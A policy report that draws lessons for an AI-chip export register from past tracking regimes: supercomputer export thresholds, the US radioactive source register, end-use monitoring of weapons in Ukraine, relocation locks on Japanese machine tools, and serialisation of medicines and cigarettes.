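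According to GAO, an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that builders had made larger clusters from readily available parts, reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, and the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. President Clinton raised the tier 3 threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, when clusters were already two and a half times as fast. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) nevertheless called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level", because single computers of up to that speed were widely available.

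The checks also did not cover clusters at all, because none of a cluster's parts was fast enough to require a notice, a licence or a visit. The Commerce Department therefore had no record of them, and an inspector could have verified every supercomputer in a country without finding its most powerful computing centre.

Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and officials at Los Alamos said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be less of a problem for China and India, because skilled labour there was cheap. Some problems could not be divided among many processors, and for those a threshold on single machines could still work.

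GAO also asked whether the government could control the switches and network cards that connected a cluster. Officials and companies thought this was nearly impossible, since manufacturers around the world sold such equipment cheaply. GAO concluded that the controls on individual machines were ineffective and called for a panel of experts to look for something better. The Commerce and Defense departments accepted most of its findings but did not want the panel.

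### Rising thresholds and a law that remains

The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries rose five times in less than three years.

| Announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000, now for military buyers as well |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 2002 threshold of 190,000 MTOPS was nearly a thousand times the 195 MTOPS of 1992, equivalent to doubling every year for a decade. Officials usually justified an increase by pointing to new products. The 2002 increase reportedly came about because a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would reach 190,000 MTOPS.

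For a time, the threshold for inspections did not rise with the threshold for licences. In September 1999 inspectors still had to visit every machine above 2,000 MTOPS, although a civilian buyer in China could by then get a computer six times that fast without a licence. Congress corrected this in October 1999 by tying the inspection threshold to the level at which exporters had to give notice, which also rose.

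President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, but the 1997 law prevented it. In May 2003, the House rejected repealing the law by 217 votes to 207. The checks therefore remained compulsory, but for fewer and fewer kinds of computer. By 2004, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to file post-shipment reports only on machines above 190,000 MTOPS.

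In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using MTOPS. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted a measure based on high-precision arithmetic that gave specialised vector processors more weight than ordinary ones. The new threshold was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", or about 2.5 trillion operations a second for a machine with ordinary processors. BIS chose that level partly because Chinese clusters of commercial parts were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. It raised the threshold again in 2011. A single H100 chip can do roughly 30 trillion high-precision operations a second, more than ten times the 2006 threshold for a whole computer with ordinary processors.

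*Title 50—War and National Defense* of the US Code still requires the inspections and the yearly report to Congress. As of July 2026, the eCFR's *High performance computers* also still requires an exporter that sends a sufficiently fast computer to a tier 3 country to report the sale to BIS by the end of the following month. The exporter must give the computer's serial number, the user's name and address, and the number of any Chinese end-user certificate. BIS therefore already has a legal model for the first entry in a chip register, although the rule doesn't require anyone to report where the computer goes next.

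Any fixed speed limit for AI chips will become outdated in the same way. If the fastest unrestricted chip runs at a quarter of the limit, and such chips double in speed every two years, they will reach the limit in four years. BIS will then have to control an ordinary product or raise the limit. Experts consulted by GAO suggested tying the limit to the list of the 500 fastest computers or to sales of mass-market processors, so that it would move automatically. One official objected that a sales index would have no connection to national security. This objection applies less to AI chips if the government aims to keep China's companies some distance behind the leaders, because a moving limit would then reflect that aim.

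If BIS raises a licence threshold, it could keep chips on the register until they are too slow to matter, even if new buyers no longer need a licence for them. It should then close those cases so that inspectors don't accumulate a backlog of visits to obsolete hardware.

### Where AI chips differ

The supercomputer controls failed mainly because substitutes were widely available. China bought about 4.5 million personal computers and workstations in 1998, and Chinese companies assembled most of them, largely with American processors. The parts in a controlled server were similar to those in an office computer, and no government could realistically restrict one without the other. AI accelerators, by contrast, are a separate product with very few makers. The main substitutes are China's own chips. If Huawei and other Chinese companies come to supply most of what the country needs, tracking American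 chips will matter less, however well it works.

In 2000 clustering was a way to avoid the controls, but today every leading developer uses it to train models. Regulators have adapted by controlling the chips themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule of January 2025, applied to "advanced computing integrated circuits". A register could list every chip in a cluster of 10,000 controlled GPUs, and anyone who added them up would have a fair idea of the cluster's power, whereas Avalon would not have appeared on any list.

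The same problem arises with chips just below the limit, such as the H20s that China bought lawfully, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. A register that also covered these chips would at least show where large numbers of them were accumulating.

There are far more AI chips than there were exported supercomputers, so officials could not feasibly check each one in person. BIS would immediately fall behind if it applied the 1997 rule to chips. But one building can hold thousands of chips, so a visit covers far more than it did in 1998, when it might cover a single machine. Officials could also check a random sample at each site, as nuclear inspectors do. Bills such as the Chip Security Act would add reports sent by the chips.

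American inspectors have no more right to enter Chinese data centres than they had in 1998. This matters less for smuggled chips than it seems, because the useful visits would be to the countries they are smuggled out of, and the first-year results outside China are somewhat encouraging. Officials checked 103 of the 199 computers there and had already planned or requested visits to most of the rest.

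The policy of January 2026 allows licensed sales of some chips to China on conditions about who may use them, much as the 1996 rules allowed sales of computers to civilian buyers. BIS would have to verify those conditions at Chinese sites, where China could again decide whether and when an inspector may enter, and who must accompany them. Checking a chip's identity and location remotely might avoid some of these restrictions, if the buyer agreed to it before delivery and the Chinese government did not forbid it. BIS would still have to rely on the buyer's records to learn who was using the chip.

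## Radioactive sources, portable missiles and machine tools after 2001

The Commerce Department usually checked on a supercomputer with a single visit, and officials could easily lose track of the machine afterward. Several newer systems track an item for years. The United States keeps a national register of its most dangerous radioactive sources and counts certain exported weapons every year by serial number. Japanese manufacturers sell machine tools that stop working when someone moves them.

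### A register of radioactive sources

A radioactive source is a small quantity of radioactive material, usually sealed in a metal capsule. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, and companies use them to sterilise medical instruments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would build a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter such material, and set it off in a city. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear material, and the Energy Department studied the problem together. According to the NRC, their May 2003 report recommended a web-based system for recording transfers, which became the National Source Tracking System.

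Anyone who held a dangerous source already needed a licence from the NRC or a state regulator. But a licence sets out what its holder may have, so a hospital licensed for ten sources might have ten or none. An export licence for chips likewise states how many a buyer may receive, and officials need other records to learn how many arrived.

The IAEA sorts sources into five categories, of which category 1 is the most dangerous, and the American register covers categories 1 and 2. The thresholds depend on the isotope, because some isotopes do more harm than others. For cobalt-60, category 1 starts at 30 terabecquerels and category 2 at 0.3, where a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second. Cobalt-60 loses half its strength every 5.3 years, so a source with twice the category 2 threshold falls below it after about 5.3 years.

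The NRC (2006) set the rules for the register. Manufacturers must give every covered source a unique serial number, and licence holders must report whenever they make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of one. Suppose a factory in Texas sends a cobalt source to a hospital in Ohio. By the end of the next business day, the factory reports the source's serial number and strength, the hospital's licence number and the expected arrival date. The hospital files its own report when the source arrives. If that report doesn't come, officials notice within days, much sooner than they would from yearly totals like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

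Each licence holder must also check the register against its actual stock once a year. *OAR 333-125-0001*, Oregon's version of the requirement, sets this check for January. If the register and the stock don't match, the licence holder must file any missing reports and then confirm by January 31 that the register is correct. The owner is doing its own material balance. This is good at catching forgotten paperwork, but an owner who had secretly sold a source could falsely confirm that it was still there, so regulators also need to inspect.

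The 2006 rule set deadlines in November 2007, but the NRC later gave licence holders until January 31, 2009 to report their stock to the register and begin reporting transfers. According to an undated NRC page, the register covers more than 76,000 sources and about 1,400 licence holders. About 52% of the sources are in category 1, and most contain cobalt-60.

Running such a register takes little work. PRIA's *NRC Renews Form for Tracking Radioactive Materials Safely*, an automated summary of a 2026 notice, gives an estimate that licence holders spend 2,181 hours a year on 17,825 reports, or about seven minutes per report. There are far more AI chips than radioactive sources, but the work would depend mostly on the number of shipments. Licence holders can already upload a file instead of filling in a form, and a server maker could list 10,000 GPUs in one file almost as easily as ten.

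### GAO's undercover purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has sent undercover investigators to buy radioactive material three times. In 2007 they used a sham company to get a genuine licence from the NRC, and suppliers then agreed to sell them more material than the licence allowed. In 2016 they tried with three fictitious companies, one of which got a licence and placed orders that together reached a category 2 quantity. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used shell companies and fraudulent licences to buy category 3 quantities from two American vendors.

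None of these tests defeated the register itself, because each purchase was too small to be recorded in it. The same threshold applied to licence checks. The NRC's independent system for verifying licences covered only categories 1 and 2, according to Defense News' *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials, prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* (2022). A seller of category 3 material could rely on the document the customer presented.

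A buyer can also combine several small purchases. Two sources that are each two-thirds of the category 2 amount together exceed the threshold by a third, yet neither sale appears in the register. HSToday reports GAO's warning that a buyer could do this by going to more than one vendor. Each vendor might see nothing odd about its own sale.

In 2016 the GAO had already recommended that the NRC track all quantities of high-risk material and consider visiting every unknown applicant before it received any. Visits would address sham companies, and wider tracking would address split purchases. Neither could replace the other, since a sham company with a valid licence could file perfect reports.

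NRC officials said in January 2022 that they had begun work on stricter licence checks for category 3, and expected the proposed rule to take 18 months to two years. The NRC and GAO still disagreed about the danger in October 2024. The NRC judged a dirty bomb mainly by the deaths and radiation injuries it would cause soon after the explosion, according to The Washington Times (2024). GAO also counted the economic and social damage, which could reach billions of dollars even with a category 3 quantity.

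A threshold for chips depends on the same kind of choice. BIS can ignore an order for 50 GPUs if it cares only about the training of leading models. But orders that small matter if it also wants to keep chips from Chinese military research, because the universities and institutes in Kondi's study bought only 56 restricted chips in total.

Buyers could split chip orders much as GAO's investigators split theirs. If sellers had to register only orders of 100 chips or more, a smuggler could buy 99 from each of ten distributors and none of the orders would be registered. BIS could prevent this by registering every data-centre chip and applying the threshold to the total that each buyer holds. It would also need to know who owns the buyers, since ten new companies may all be ordering for one customer.

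The November 2026 rule on remote access may have a similar weakness. Its threshold is about 760 H100s at a data centre, so a Chinese company that rented 700 at each of ten data centres would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold at any of them. BIS could find such a company only by combining the customer records of all ten.

Sham buyers are a more serious problem for a chip register than split orders. If a shell company in Malaysia bought 5,000 GPUs, the register would correctly show that it had them, and the entry might make the company look respectable. BIS or the seller would have to confirm before the sale that the buyer had a real business. Sellers should also check any licence with BIS directly, because a copy from the buyer proves little.

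Like ATF, the NRC can enforce its rules by withdrawing licences from holders in the United States, but BIS would have no such power over most foreign buyers.

### Counting missiles and night-vision devices

The Stinger, which shoots down aircraft, and the Javelin, which destroys tanks, are missiles that one or two soldiers can carry. A thief could hide one in a van, and a terrorist could use a Stinger against an airliner. The US Defense Department therefore monitors these missiles more closely than most of the weapons it supplies to other countries. Its monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, requires officials to inspect the recipient's storage buildings. They must also check every item by serial number within 90 days of delivery and once a year after that.

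The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American aid to Ukraine, counts 21 types of equipment under these stricter rules. The United States has supplied eight of them to Ukraine, including portable night-vision devices, which cost much less than missiles but are easy to resell.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the normal procedure impossible. The American embassy in Kyiv closed just as thousands of missiles began to arrive. In July, American staff started checking equipment at transport hubs in a neighbouring country, and in October they resumed a few inspections inside Ukraine. Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024) describes one location where a single inspector had to cover equipment going to several hubs.

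The Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) found that the resulting backlog of overdue inventories covered equipment worth $1.005 billion. The office's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (December 2024) reported that the backlog had shrunk to a fifth of that value, even though Ukraine had received much more equipment in the meantime.

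| Date | Share of items overdue | Value overdue | Value of all items under the stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2023 | 87% | Not given | Not given |
| June 2, 2023 | 60% | $1.005 billion | $1.699 billion |
| May 31, 2024 | 12% | $200 million | $2.61 billion |

Most of the improvement came from letting Ukraine do more of the counting. In December 2022 the Defense Department changed its rules to accept inventories taken by the recipient's own forces in a war zone. Ukrainian units agreed to count missiles every quarter and night-vision devices twice a year, and used barcode scanners for some of the work. In a sample of 303 items supplied up to March 2023, Ukrainian personnel had checked 73, while Americans had checked 15 inside Ukraine and 47 at the hubs.

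The American armed services also became quicker at sending serial numbers to the central database before a shipment left. Without those numbers, an inspector in Poland had nothing to check a crate against. In a later sample, which left out weapons donated by other countries, staff had entered 137 of 141 items within 45 days of transfer.

### Overdue records and lost weapons

A record is overdue when the database has no inventory for that item within the required time. The weapon is not necessarily lost. It may be in a depot that nobody has visited, or a soldier may have fired it. The scope of the January 2024 evaluation did not include whether anyone had diverted equipment. Army Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024) adds that most of the equipment with poor records was night-vision devices.

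The follow-up found that about two-thirds of the items overdue in April 2024 had reached Ukraine in 2022, and that 91% of those had never been inventoried. Over half of the uncounted items were missiles. At the time, Ukrainian forces did not record the serial number of each missile they fired, so the inspector general concluded that they had probably used many of the uncounted missiles in combat. American officials in Kyiv agreed.

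The records were also sometimes wrong in the other direction. Ukrainian forces listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, but found them in stock during a later count. An owner who reports equipment as destroyed may therefore be honestly mistaken.

Combat is a weaker explanation for missing equipment when it is reusable. Soldiers remove a Stinger's gripstock, the unit with the handle and trigger, from an empty launch tube and attach it to a new one. A memo from the Office of Senator Vance (2024) drew attention to 68 gripstocks that Ukrainian personnel had not inventoried. Some may have been destroyed at the front, but nobody could assume that they had been used up.

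By June 2026 the Defense Department had found no credible evidence that anyone had illicitly diverted or misused the weapons it supplied to Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. The department does not count capture by Russian troops as illicit diversion. Its finding is reasonable evidence against large-scale trafficking but weaker evidence against small thefts, because American staff still cannot travel freely near the front.

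Records were worst for weapons from other countries. A government that had bought Stingers from the United States needed the State Department's approval to pass them on, but often nobody told the offices that kept the database. The inspector general examined 175 donated items and found no inventory for 52 of them. Only one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample had been counted on its way into Ukraine.

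In one case, the database listed a batch of donated Stingers as Ukrainian because the State Department had approved the transfer. There was no inventory for 99% of the batch. American officials in the donor country believed its government had never sent the weapons.

BIS would face the same difficulty whenever one company sold chips to another, because approving a sale does not prove delivery. A chip register should therefore transfer a GPU to its new owner only after the recipient has confirmed its serial number, and the seller should remain responsible for it until then. The register for radioactive sources already works roughly this way, with the sender and the recipient each reporting the transfer.

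A chip register should also record chips "not yet checked" separately from chips "missing after a search". If BIS announced that inventories for 200,000 chips were overdue, newspapers might report that 200,000 chips had been smuggled. The overdue figure would still help BIS see where inspectors had been unable to go, or which owners were slow to answer.

An overdue chip would deserve more suspicion than an overdue missile. A missile may be missing because it was fired, but chips aren't used up that way, and owners can keep those that fail or return them to the maker. Inspectors would also work in far easier conditions in a Malaysian data centre than in wartime Ukraine. If they couldn't find a large number of chips there, there would be few innocent explanations.

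Chip owners could do most of the counting themselves, as Ukrainian soldiers did for missiles, because software can read thousands of built-in GPU keys far faster than a soldier can scan crates. But Ukraine had a strong reason to count honestly because it depended on further deliveries, and a shell company has no such reason. BIS should therefore save its own inspectors for new buyers and for random checks on everyone else.

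### Machine tools that stop when moved

Machine tools cut or grind metal into precise shapes. Governments control exports of the most capable ones because they can make parts for submarines, jet engines, nuclear weapons and the centrifuges that enrich uranium. These machines are expensive and last for decades, and owners often resell them, so a manufacturer that knows its first customer well may still not know who owns the machine ten years later.

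Some Japanese manufacturers have responded by building relocation detectors into their machines. American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* describes Mazak's version. Each time the machine is installed or moved, it will not run until someone enters a unique passcode. The owner has to get the code from Mazak, which gives the company a chance to ask where the machine is and who has it.

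The detector has to register a move even if the machine has no internet connection. One method, described in a patent application on uspto.report, is to measure rotation. A machine tool normally faces the same way for years, but movers have to turn it to get it out of a building and onto a lorry. The detector records how far the machine has turned and uses the largest angle to determine whether someone has moved it.

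Other detectors use different signals. DMG MORI's *Export Control* says the company fits satellite positioning devices to all its machines. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns buyers that a machine with a detector will also stop after unusually strong vibration. An earthquake could presumably lock a machine that nobody had moved.

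Manufacturers introduced the locks largely on their own initiative. Mazak's president, Tomohisa Yamazaki, launched the company's scheme and applied it to every machine, with no exceptions for trusted customers. DMG MORI says its devices guard against military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy. In a bankruptcy, a liquidator who wants to pay creditors may sell the machines to the highest bidder. A failed cloud company's GPUs could be sold in the same way.

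Japan's government adds legal commitments to the technical controls. Buyers of certain machines give the trade ministry, METI, written assurances about how they will use them. One form of assurance forbids export, and a buyer who needs to export the machine must consult the supplier first. According to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024), a buyer who breaks these promises may lose service even for other machines it has used properly. A factory that depends on the manufacturer's engineers would take this threat seriously, and enforcing it would not require winning a court case abroad.

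The assurances stay in force until the buyer sells or scraps the machine, so each resale is a weak point. In *For local subsidiaries and trading firms* (2024), the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association therefore asks local dealers to help the Japanese exporter find out where the machine will go next and what the new owner will do with it. If the old owner doesn't disclose the sale, the new owner should still have to ask the manufacturer for a code because of the lock.

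### How well the locks work

There is little public evidence on how well the locks work. A fair test would establish how many diverted machines had a working detector, and how many of those still ran after being moved. A Japanese machine in a Russian or Chinese arms factory would not by itself show that a lock had failed, because the machine might be older than the locks or have arrived lawfully. Someone might also have tricked the manufacturer into supplying the code.

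Manufacturers interviewed for *Digitizing Export Controls*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said they could see if a mainframe computer suddenly appeared in Iran and that they told the US government when this happened. Some said they could also shut down equipment there remotely. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from unnamed companies and cover only the diversions that somebody noticed.

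A lock can't help when the manufacturer is breaking the rules. Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008) reports a police raid on Horkos, a company in Hiroshima. The authorities suspected it of describing advanced machine tools as simpler models that did not need an export licence. If so, the machines went where the company meant to send them, and it would have had no reason to withhold a code.

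Without tracking, however, manufacturers don't always know where their valuable equipment is. In Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*, Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry at Tufts University who studied the resale of chipmaking machines, described manufacturers that could not locate their machines after several sales. He said they had little incentive to find out, because they often faced no direct legal liability for what later owners did. Miller expected governments to start requiring location tracking.

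### Who controls the lock

A manufacturer that can refuse a code can stop its customer's factory. Mazak acknowledged that this might make some customers reluctant to buy, according to American Machinist. CSIS found that European companies typically insisted on disabling tracking devices in American equipment because they feared the National Security Agency could use them as a back door. Chinese officials have raised similar fears about remote control of American AI chips.

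Buyers accept more invasive monitoring when they have no alternative. Experts told CSIS that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had decided that more production capacity was worth such monitoring. Nvidia could probably impose similar conditions while its chips remain well ahead, but this would also give its customers a reason to help a rival catch up. According to CSIS, overly strict American controls on night-vision goggles encouraged other countries to build their own industries.

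Most of the people CSIS interviewed wanted to divide the responsibility. The manufacturer would receive the data from its machines and report anything odd, and the government would decide whether to shut a machine down. This would keep most commercial data from the government and spare enforcement agents a job they felt unprepared for. One former official asked how an agent with a gun and a badge was supposed to know "what all these 1s and 0s mean".

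The Japanese locks leave more of the decision to the manufacturer, which can issue or refuse a code. This is quick, but the company wants to keep its customers and may accept a weak explanation. If governments wanted chip makers to run such a system, they would have to specify which explanations justify a code and who pays when a refusal is mistaken.

A shutdown can also do a lot of damage. CSIS contrasts a flight simulator, which an official can turn off without hurting anyone, with an aircraft in flight. A large GPU cluster falls somewhere between the two, because many customers may be using it and shutting it down to stop a suspected smuggler could also cut off a hospital. Officials should usually first try the gentler responses CSIS lists, such as watching for longer, questioning the owner or sending an inspector.

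Finally, anyone who gained control of the mechanism could stop machines that their owners were using lawfully. CSIS points out that a compromised device may be worse than no device, because it creates a new danger. The risk would be greater for chips than for machine tools, because attackers could try to reach thousands of GPUs at once over a network.

### Locking a GPU to its site

The mechanical detectors would be no use for GPUs. A machine tool weighs several tonnes and rarely moves, whereas a technician can carry a GPU in one hand and may replace several in a day. CSIS's interviewees also thought that the tracking technology they were discussing would not fit inside a microprocessor. Recent Nvidia GPUs have built-in keys, which makes that objection much weaker.

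A comparable lock for chips could use those keys. Nvidia would send each GPU a signed permission to run at a particular site, and the GPU would not start without one. If the GPU later responded from another location or stopped responding, Nvidia would not renew the permission. The design would have to prevent a smuggler from copying an old permission or removing the check from the software.

Honest owners would also trigger the lock far more often with GPUs than with machine tools. If technicians moved 1% of a company's 100,000 GPUs between sites each month, Nvidia would have to clear 1,000 moves a month. It could automate the clearances to avoid delays, but then smugglers would only have to give answers that satisfied a program. Permission to move chips among all of a company's declared sites would reduce the work without allowing moves elsewhere.

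A lock would work where inspectors can't go. A register can show that a GPU is missing, and an inventory can confirm it, but neither stops the chip from running in a Chinese data centre. Like Mazak's passcode, a chip lock could also apply from the first installation, so GPUs stolen or diverted on the way to a customer would never start.

A relocation lock would not respond to a change of owner or user, though. When Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company, no chip had to move, so such a lock would not have been triggered.

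## Numbering every pack of medicine and cigarettes since the 2010s

The American register of radioactive sources covers about 76,000 items. *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (Mjaanes, 2025) describes a much larger system, which checks individual packs of medicine in 31 European countries and covers some 10 billion packs a year. That is about 27 million packs a day, more than the world's stock of AI chips, which is about 20 million H100-equivalents. A chip register would be small compared with the medicine system. The harder questions are who would have to report to it and whether they would have any reason to do so.

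Serialisation means giving every pack of a mass-produced good its own number. A batch number covers thousands of packs, so it cannot show whether a particular pack is a copy or was stolen. Governments required individual numbers on medicines mainly to keep fakes out of pharmacies, and on cigarettes mainly to stop smugglers from avoiding tax.

### A pack's journey in the United States

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires a square barcode on each pack of most prescription medicines. Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers* lists the four items in the code: a product number, a serial number, a lot number for the production batch and an expiry date. The product number is the same on every box of, for example, 30 heart pills of one strength, and the serial number distinguishes each box from the rest.

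A factory that packs 48 of these boxes in a case and 40 cases on a pallet can give each case and pallet its own code and record which boxes are inside. This is called aggregation. A wholesaler can then scan the pallet's code to look up which 1,920 boxes should be there without opening anything. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the factory's records. If a worker replaced a damaged box after the factory's cameras had read the case, every later company would record the wrong serial number until somebody opened the case.

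Server makers could use the same method, with one label standing for eight GPUs. Technicians replace failed GPUs, so the records would soon go out of date, but software could correct them by reading the built-in keys.

When the factory sells the pallet, it sends the wholesaler an electronic record of the sale, and the wholesaler does the same for the pharmacy. Each company must check that the other is properly licensed or registered, and keep the records for six years. The government runs no central database, so if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, wants to trace a box, it asks the companies for their records, much as ATF does with a gun.

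If a pharmacist notices a misspelt label, the law requires the pharmacy to set the suspect boxes aside and investigate. Staff compare the boxes with the sale records and ask the manufacturer whether it issued the numbers on them. They must check at least three boxes or 10% of the suspect stock, whichever is more. The manufacturer normally has 24 hours to answer. If there is credible evidence that a box is fake, stolen or diverted, the pharmacy must keep it from patients and tell the FDA and its trading partners within another 24 hours.

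An investigation starts only if someone becomes suspicious. American law does not require pharmacists to check each box with the manufacturer before giving it to a patient.

### Checking at the counter in Europe

In the European Union, pharmacists check a pack's number when they dispense the medicine. The EU adopted its Falsified Medicines Directive in 2011, and the numbering rules took effect in February 2019. According to *EU Hub Alerts and Compliance Risk*, from the tracking software company rfxcel, the manufacturer uploads each pack's number to a European hub, which passes it to the database of the country where the pack will be sold. The pharmacist scans the pack, and the database compares the number with its own record.

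If the number is valid, the database marks the pack as dispensed, and any later check of the same number will fail. Each pack also has a tamper-evident seal, because a criminal could otherwise put fake pills in a genuine box.

According to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), wholesalers don't have to scan packs that come directly from the manufacturer or its designated wholesaler. The databases therefore record the beginning and end of a pack's journey but little of the middle, so they cannot show where packs are or how many are in stock. Manufacturers want the system to follow packs throughout, and some national regulators agree because it might help them prevent shortages.

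The two designs detect different problems:

| Problem | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Invented serial number | A company finds it by comparing the pack with the sale records or asking the manufacturer | The pharmacist's scan raises an alert |
| Number copied from a genuine pack | The manufacturer may confirm the number as genuine, so detection depends on the sale records | The first pack scanned passes, even if it is the fake, and the second raises an alert |
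| Stolen pack | The thief has no valid sale record to pass on, so an honest buyer should refuse it | It passes unless the manufacturer has cancelled the number or a hospital has already checked the pack out |
| Genuine pack in the wrong country | Foreign pharmacies do not check American records | It can pass in another member country, and nobody checks it outside the system |

The Commission's report describes a real case of the third problem, in which thieves took a colon-cancer medicine from hospitals, tampered with it and sold it back into the legal trade under false credentials. Both authorised and unauthorised wholesalers handled it. American-style records would help investigators find the first false seller. A European scan would help if the hospitals had already checked the packs out.

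The last problem in the table is the one that matters for chips, because a smuggled H100 is a genuine product in the wrong country. BIS wants to keep such products from leaving the legal trade, while medicine regulators are trying to keep false ones out. If someone takes a pack of medicine out of Europe and never brings it back, its number stays active until the pack expires, and no alert goes off.

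A European-style check for duplicates would also have missed the copied stickers in the Supermicro case, because it works only if somebody scans both items. An inspector in Southeast Asia would have scanned the dummy machine, but nobody would have scanned the real server in China.

### False alerts

The European system began with far more alerts than pharmacists could handle. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported a false alert rate of 3%. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the non-profit that runs the hub, warned that up to 2,000 products might run short if pharmacists withheld every pack that raised an alert. It wanted alerts cut at least a hundredfold before governments began full enforcement. In the meantime, pharmacists kept dispensing these packs, so a fake could also have got through.

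Many companies were not ready either. Seven months after the launch, EMVO estimated that 40% of manufacturers and 25% of pharmacies, wholesalers and other users had not connected, according to *Track & Trace*, an industry news report. Some of those manufacturers may not have made a batch since the launch.

Performance has improved a good deal since then. Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update* gives an alert rate of 0.08% for December 2025, about one thirty-seventh of the rate at launch. That is still above EMVO's target of 0.05%. Pharmacists and other users checked out 90% of packs that month, up from 74% in September 2023.

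False alerts can lead to missing scans. Some pharmacists admitted to the Commission's researchers that they skipped the scan because alerts held up their customers. The main causes of alerts were errors in the manufacturers' data, faulty scanners and staff checking out the same pack twice. The database can't distinguish a pack scanned twice by mistake from a genuine pack and a copy, so somebody has to investigate.

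At an alert rate of 0.08%, the system's roughly 14 billion transactions a year would produce about 11 million alerts. The European Medicines Agency, which coordinates reports on medicines authorised for the whole EU, had recorded only 11 confirmed cases of fake medicine between 2019 and the Commission's report in July 2024. National regulators may have found others among the medicines they authorise themselves.

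So few cases could mean either that the system deters criminals or that there was little to deter. Most of the fakes that authorities find are outside the legal trade, often on unauthorised websites, and the Commission thinks the system helps keep them there. But every national regulator that answered its survey said the legal supply was already safe before the rules took effect. The agency had counted 30 cases between 2011 and 2016, but these were potential rather than confirmed, so they aren't a fair comparison.

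The benefit would have to be weighed against a considerable cost, though the Commission's report gives no total. Drug companies pay for the databases, and pharmacies supply the labour. If each scan takes three seconds, scanning 10 billion packs a year takes more than eight million hours.

False alerts would be easier to manage for chips. If a register covered five million chips and each reported once a month, an alert rate of 0.08% would produce 4,000 cases a month. BIS could probably cope with that if chipmakers resolved the simple ones. At Europe's initial rate of 3%, there would be 150,000 a month, so an alert from a new register should not automatically lead to a chip being shut down or seized.

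### American postponements

The American system has taken even longer to introduce. Companies originally had until November 2023, ten years after Congress passed the law, to exchange electronic data on individual packs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. The FDA first allowed them another year to get their systems working. When that was not enough, it granted exemptions with staggered end dates, which it lists in *Waivers and exemptions beyond stabilization period*:

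| Type of company | End of exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | May 27, 2025 |
| Wholesale distributors | August 27, 2025 |
| Pharmacies and other dispensers with 26 or more full-time employees | November 27, 2025 |
| Smaller dispensers | November 27, 2026, later extended to November 27, 2027 |

The last extension appears in the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. A dispenser counts as small if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) describes tracing individual packs as persistently difficult, particularly for small pharmacies with less money for the necessary software. Congress had required the FDA to assess whether small pharmacies could do this tracing, and the agency needed more time to finish the assessment.

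More than 500 small dispensers answered the FDA's survey, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the trade association for independent pharmacies. The exemption covers only some of small dispensers' duties. They must still buy from authorised sellers, keep access to sale records and investigate suspect products. Larger companies no longer have a general exemption, but they can ask the FDA for a waiver.

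The United States will therefore have taken at least 14 years to go from the law to full operation. Europe also took about 14 years to go from its directive to a check-out rate of 90%, and Italy joined only in 2026. Several generations of AI chips could become obsolete in that time.

BIS could move faster because it would deal with a few chip makers and perhaps thousands of buyers, whereas the European system has more than 145,000 users. But it could not safely copy the exemption for small businesses because a small chip reseller, unlike most small pharmacies, may be a shell company that a smuggler recently set up. If BIS had to phase in a register, it could start with the fastest chips and require every seller of those chips to take part.

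### Following cigarettes to the shop

Cigarette smuggling resembles chip smuggling more closely than medicine fraud does. A patient who is sold fake heart pills would want the pharmacist to detect them. A smoker who buys untaxed cigarettes saves money and the seller makes a profit, so neither has a reason to report the sale.

The main international agreement on illicit tobacco is the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a World Health Organization treaty in force since 2018. It requires member governments to set up tracking systems with individual marks on cigarette packs. The EU and 19 of its member states belong to it, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026). The EU began tracking cigarettes and rolling tobacco in 2019. It extended the system to all tobacco products in May 2024, according to the European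 Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026).

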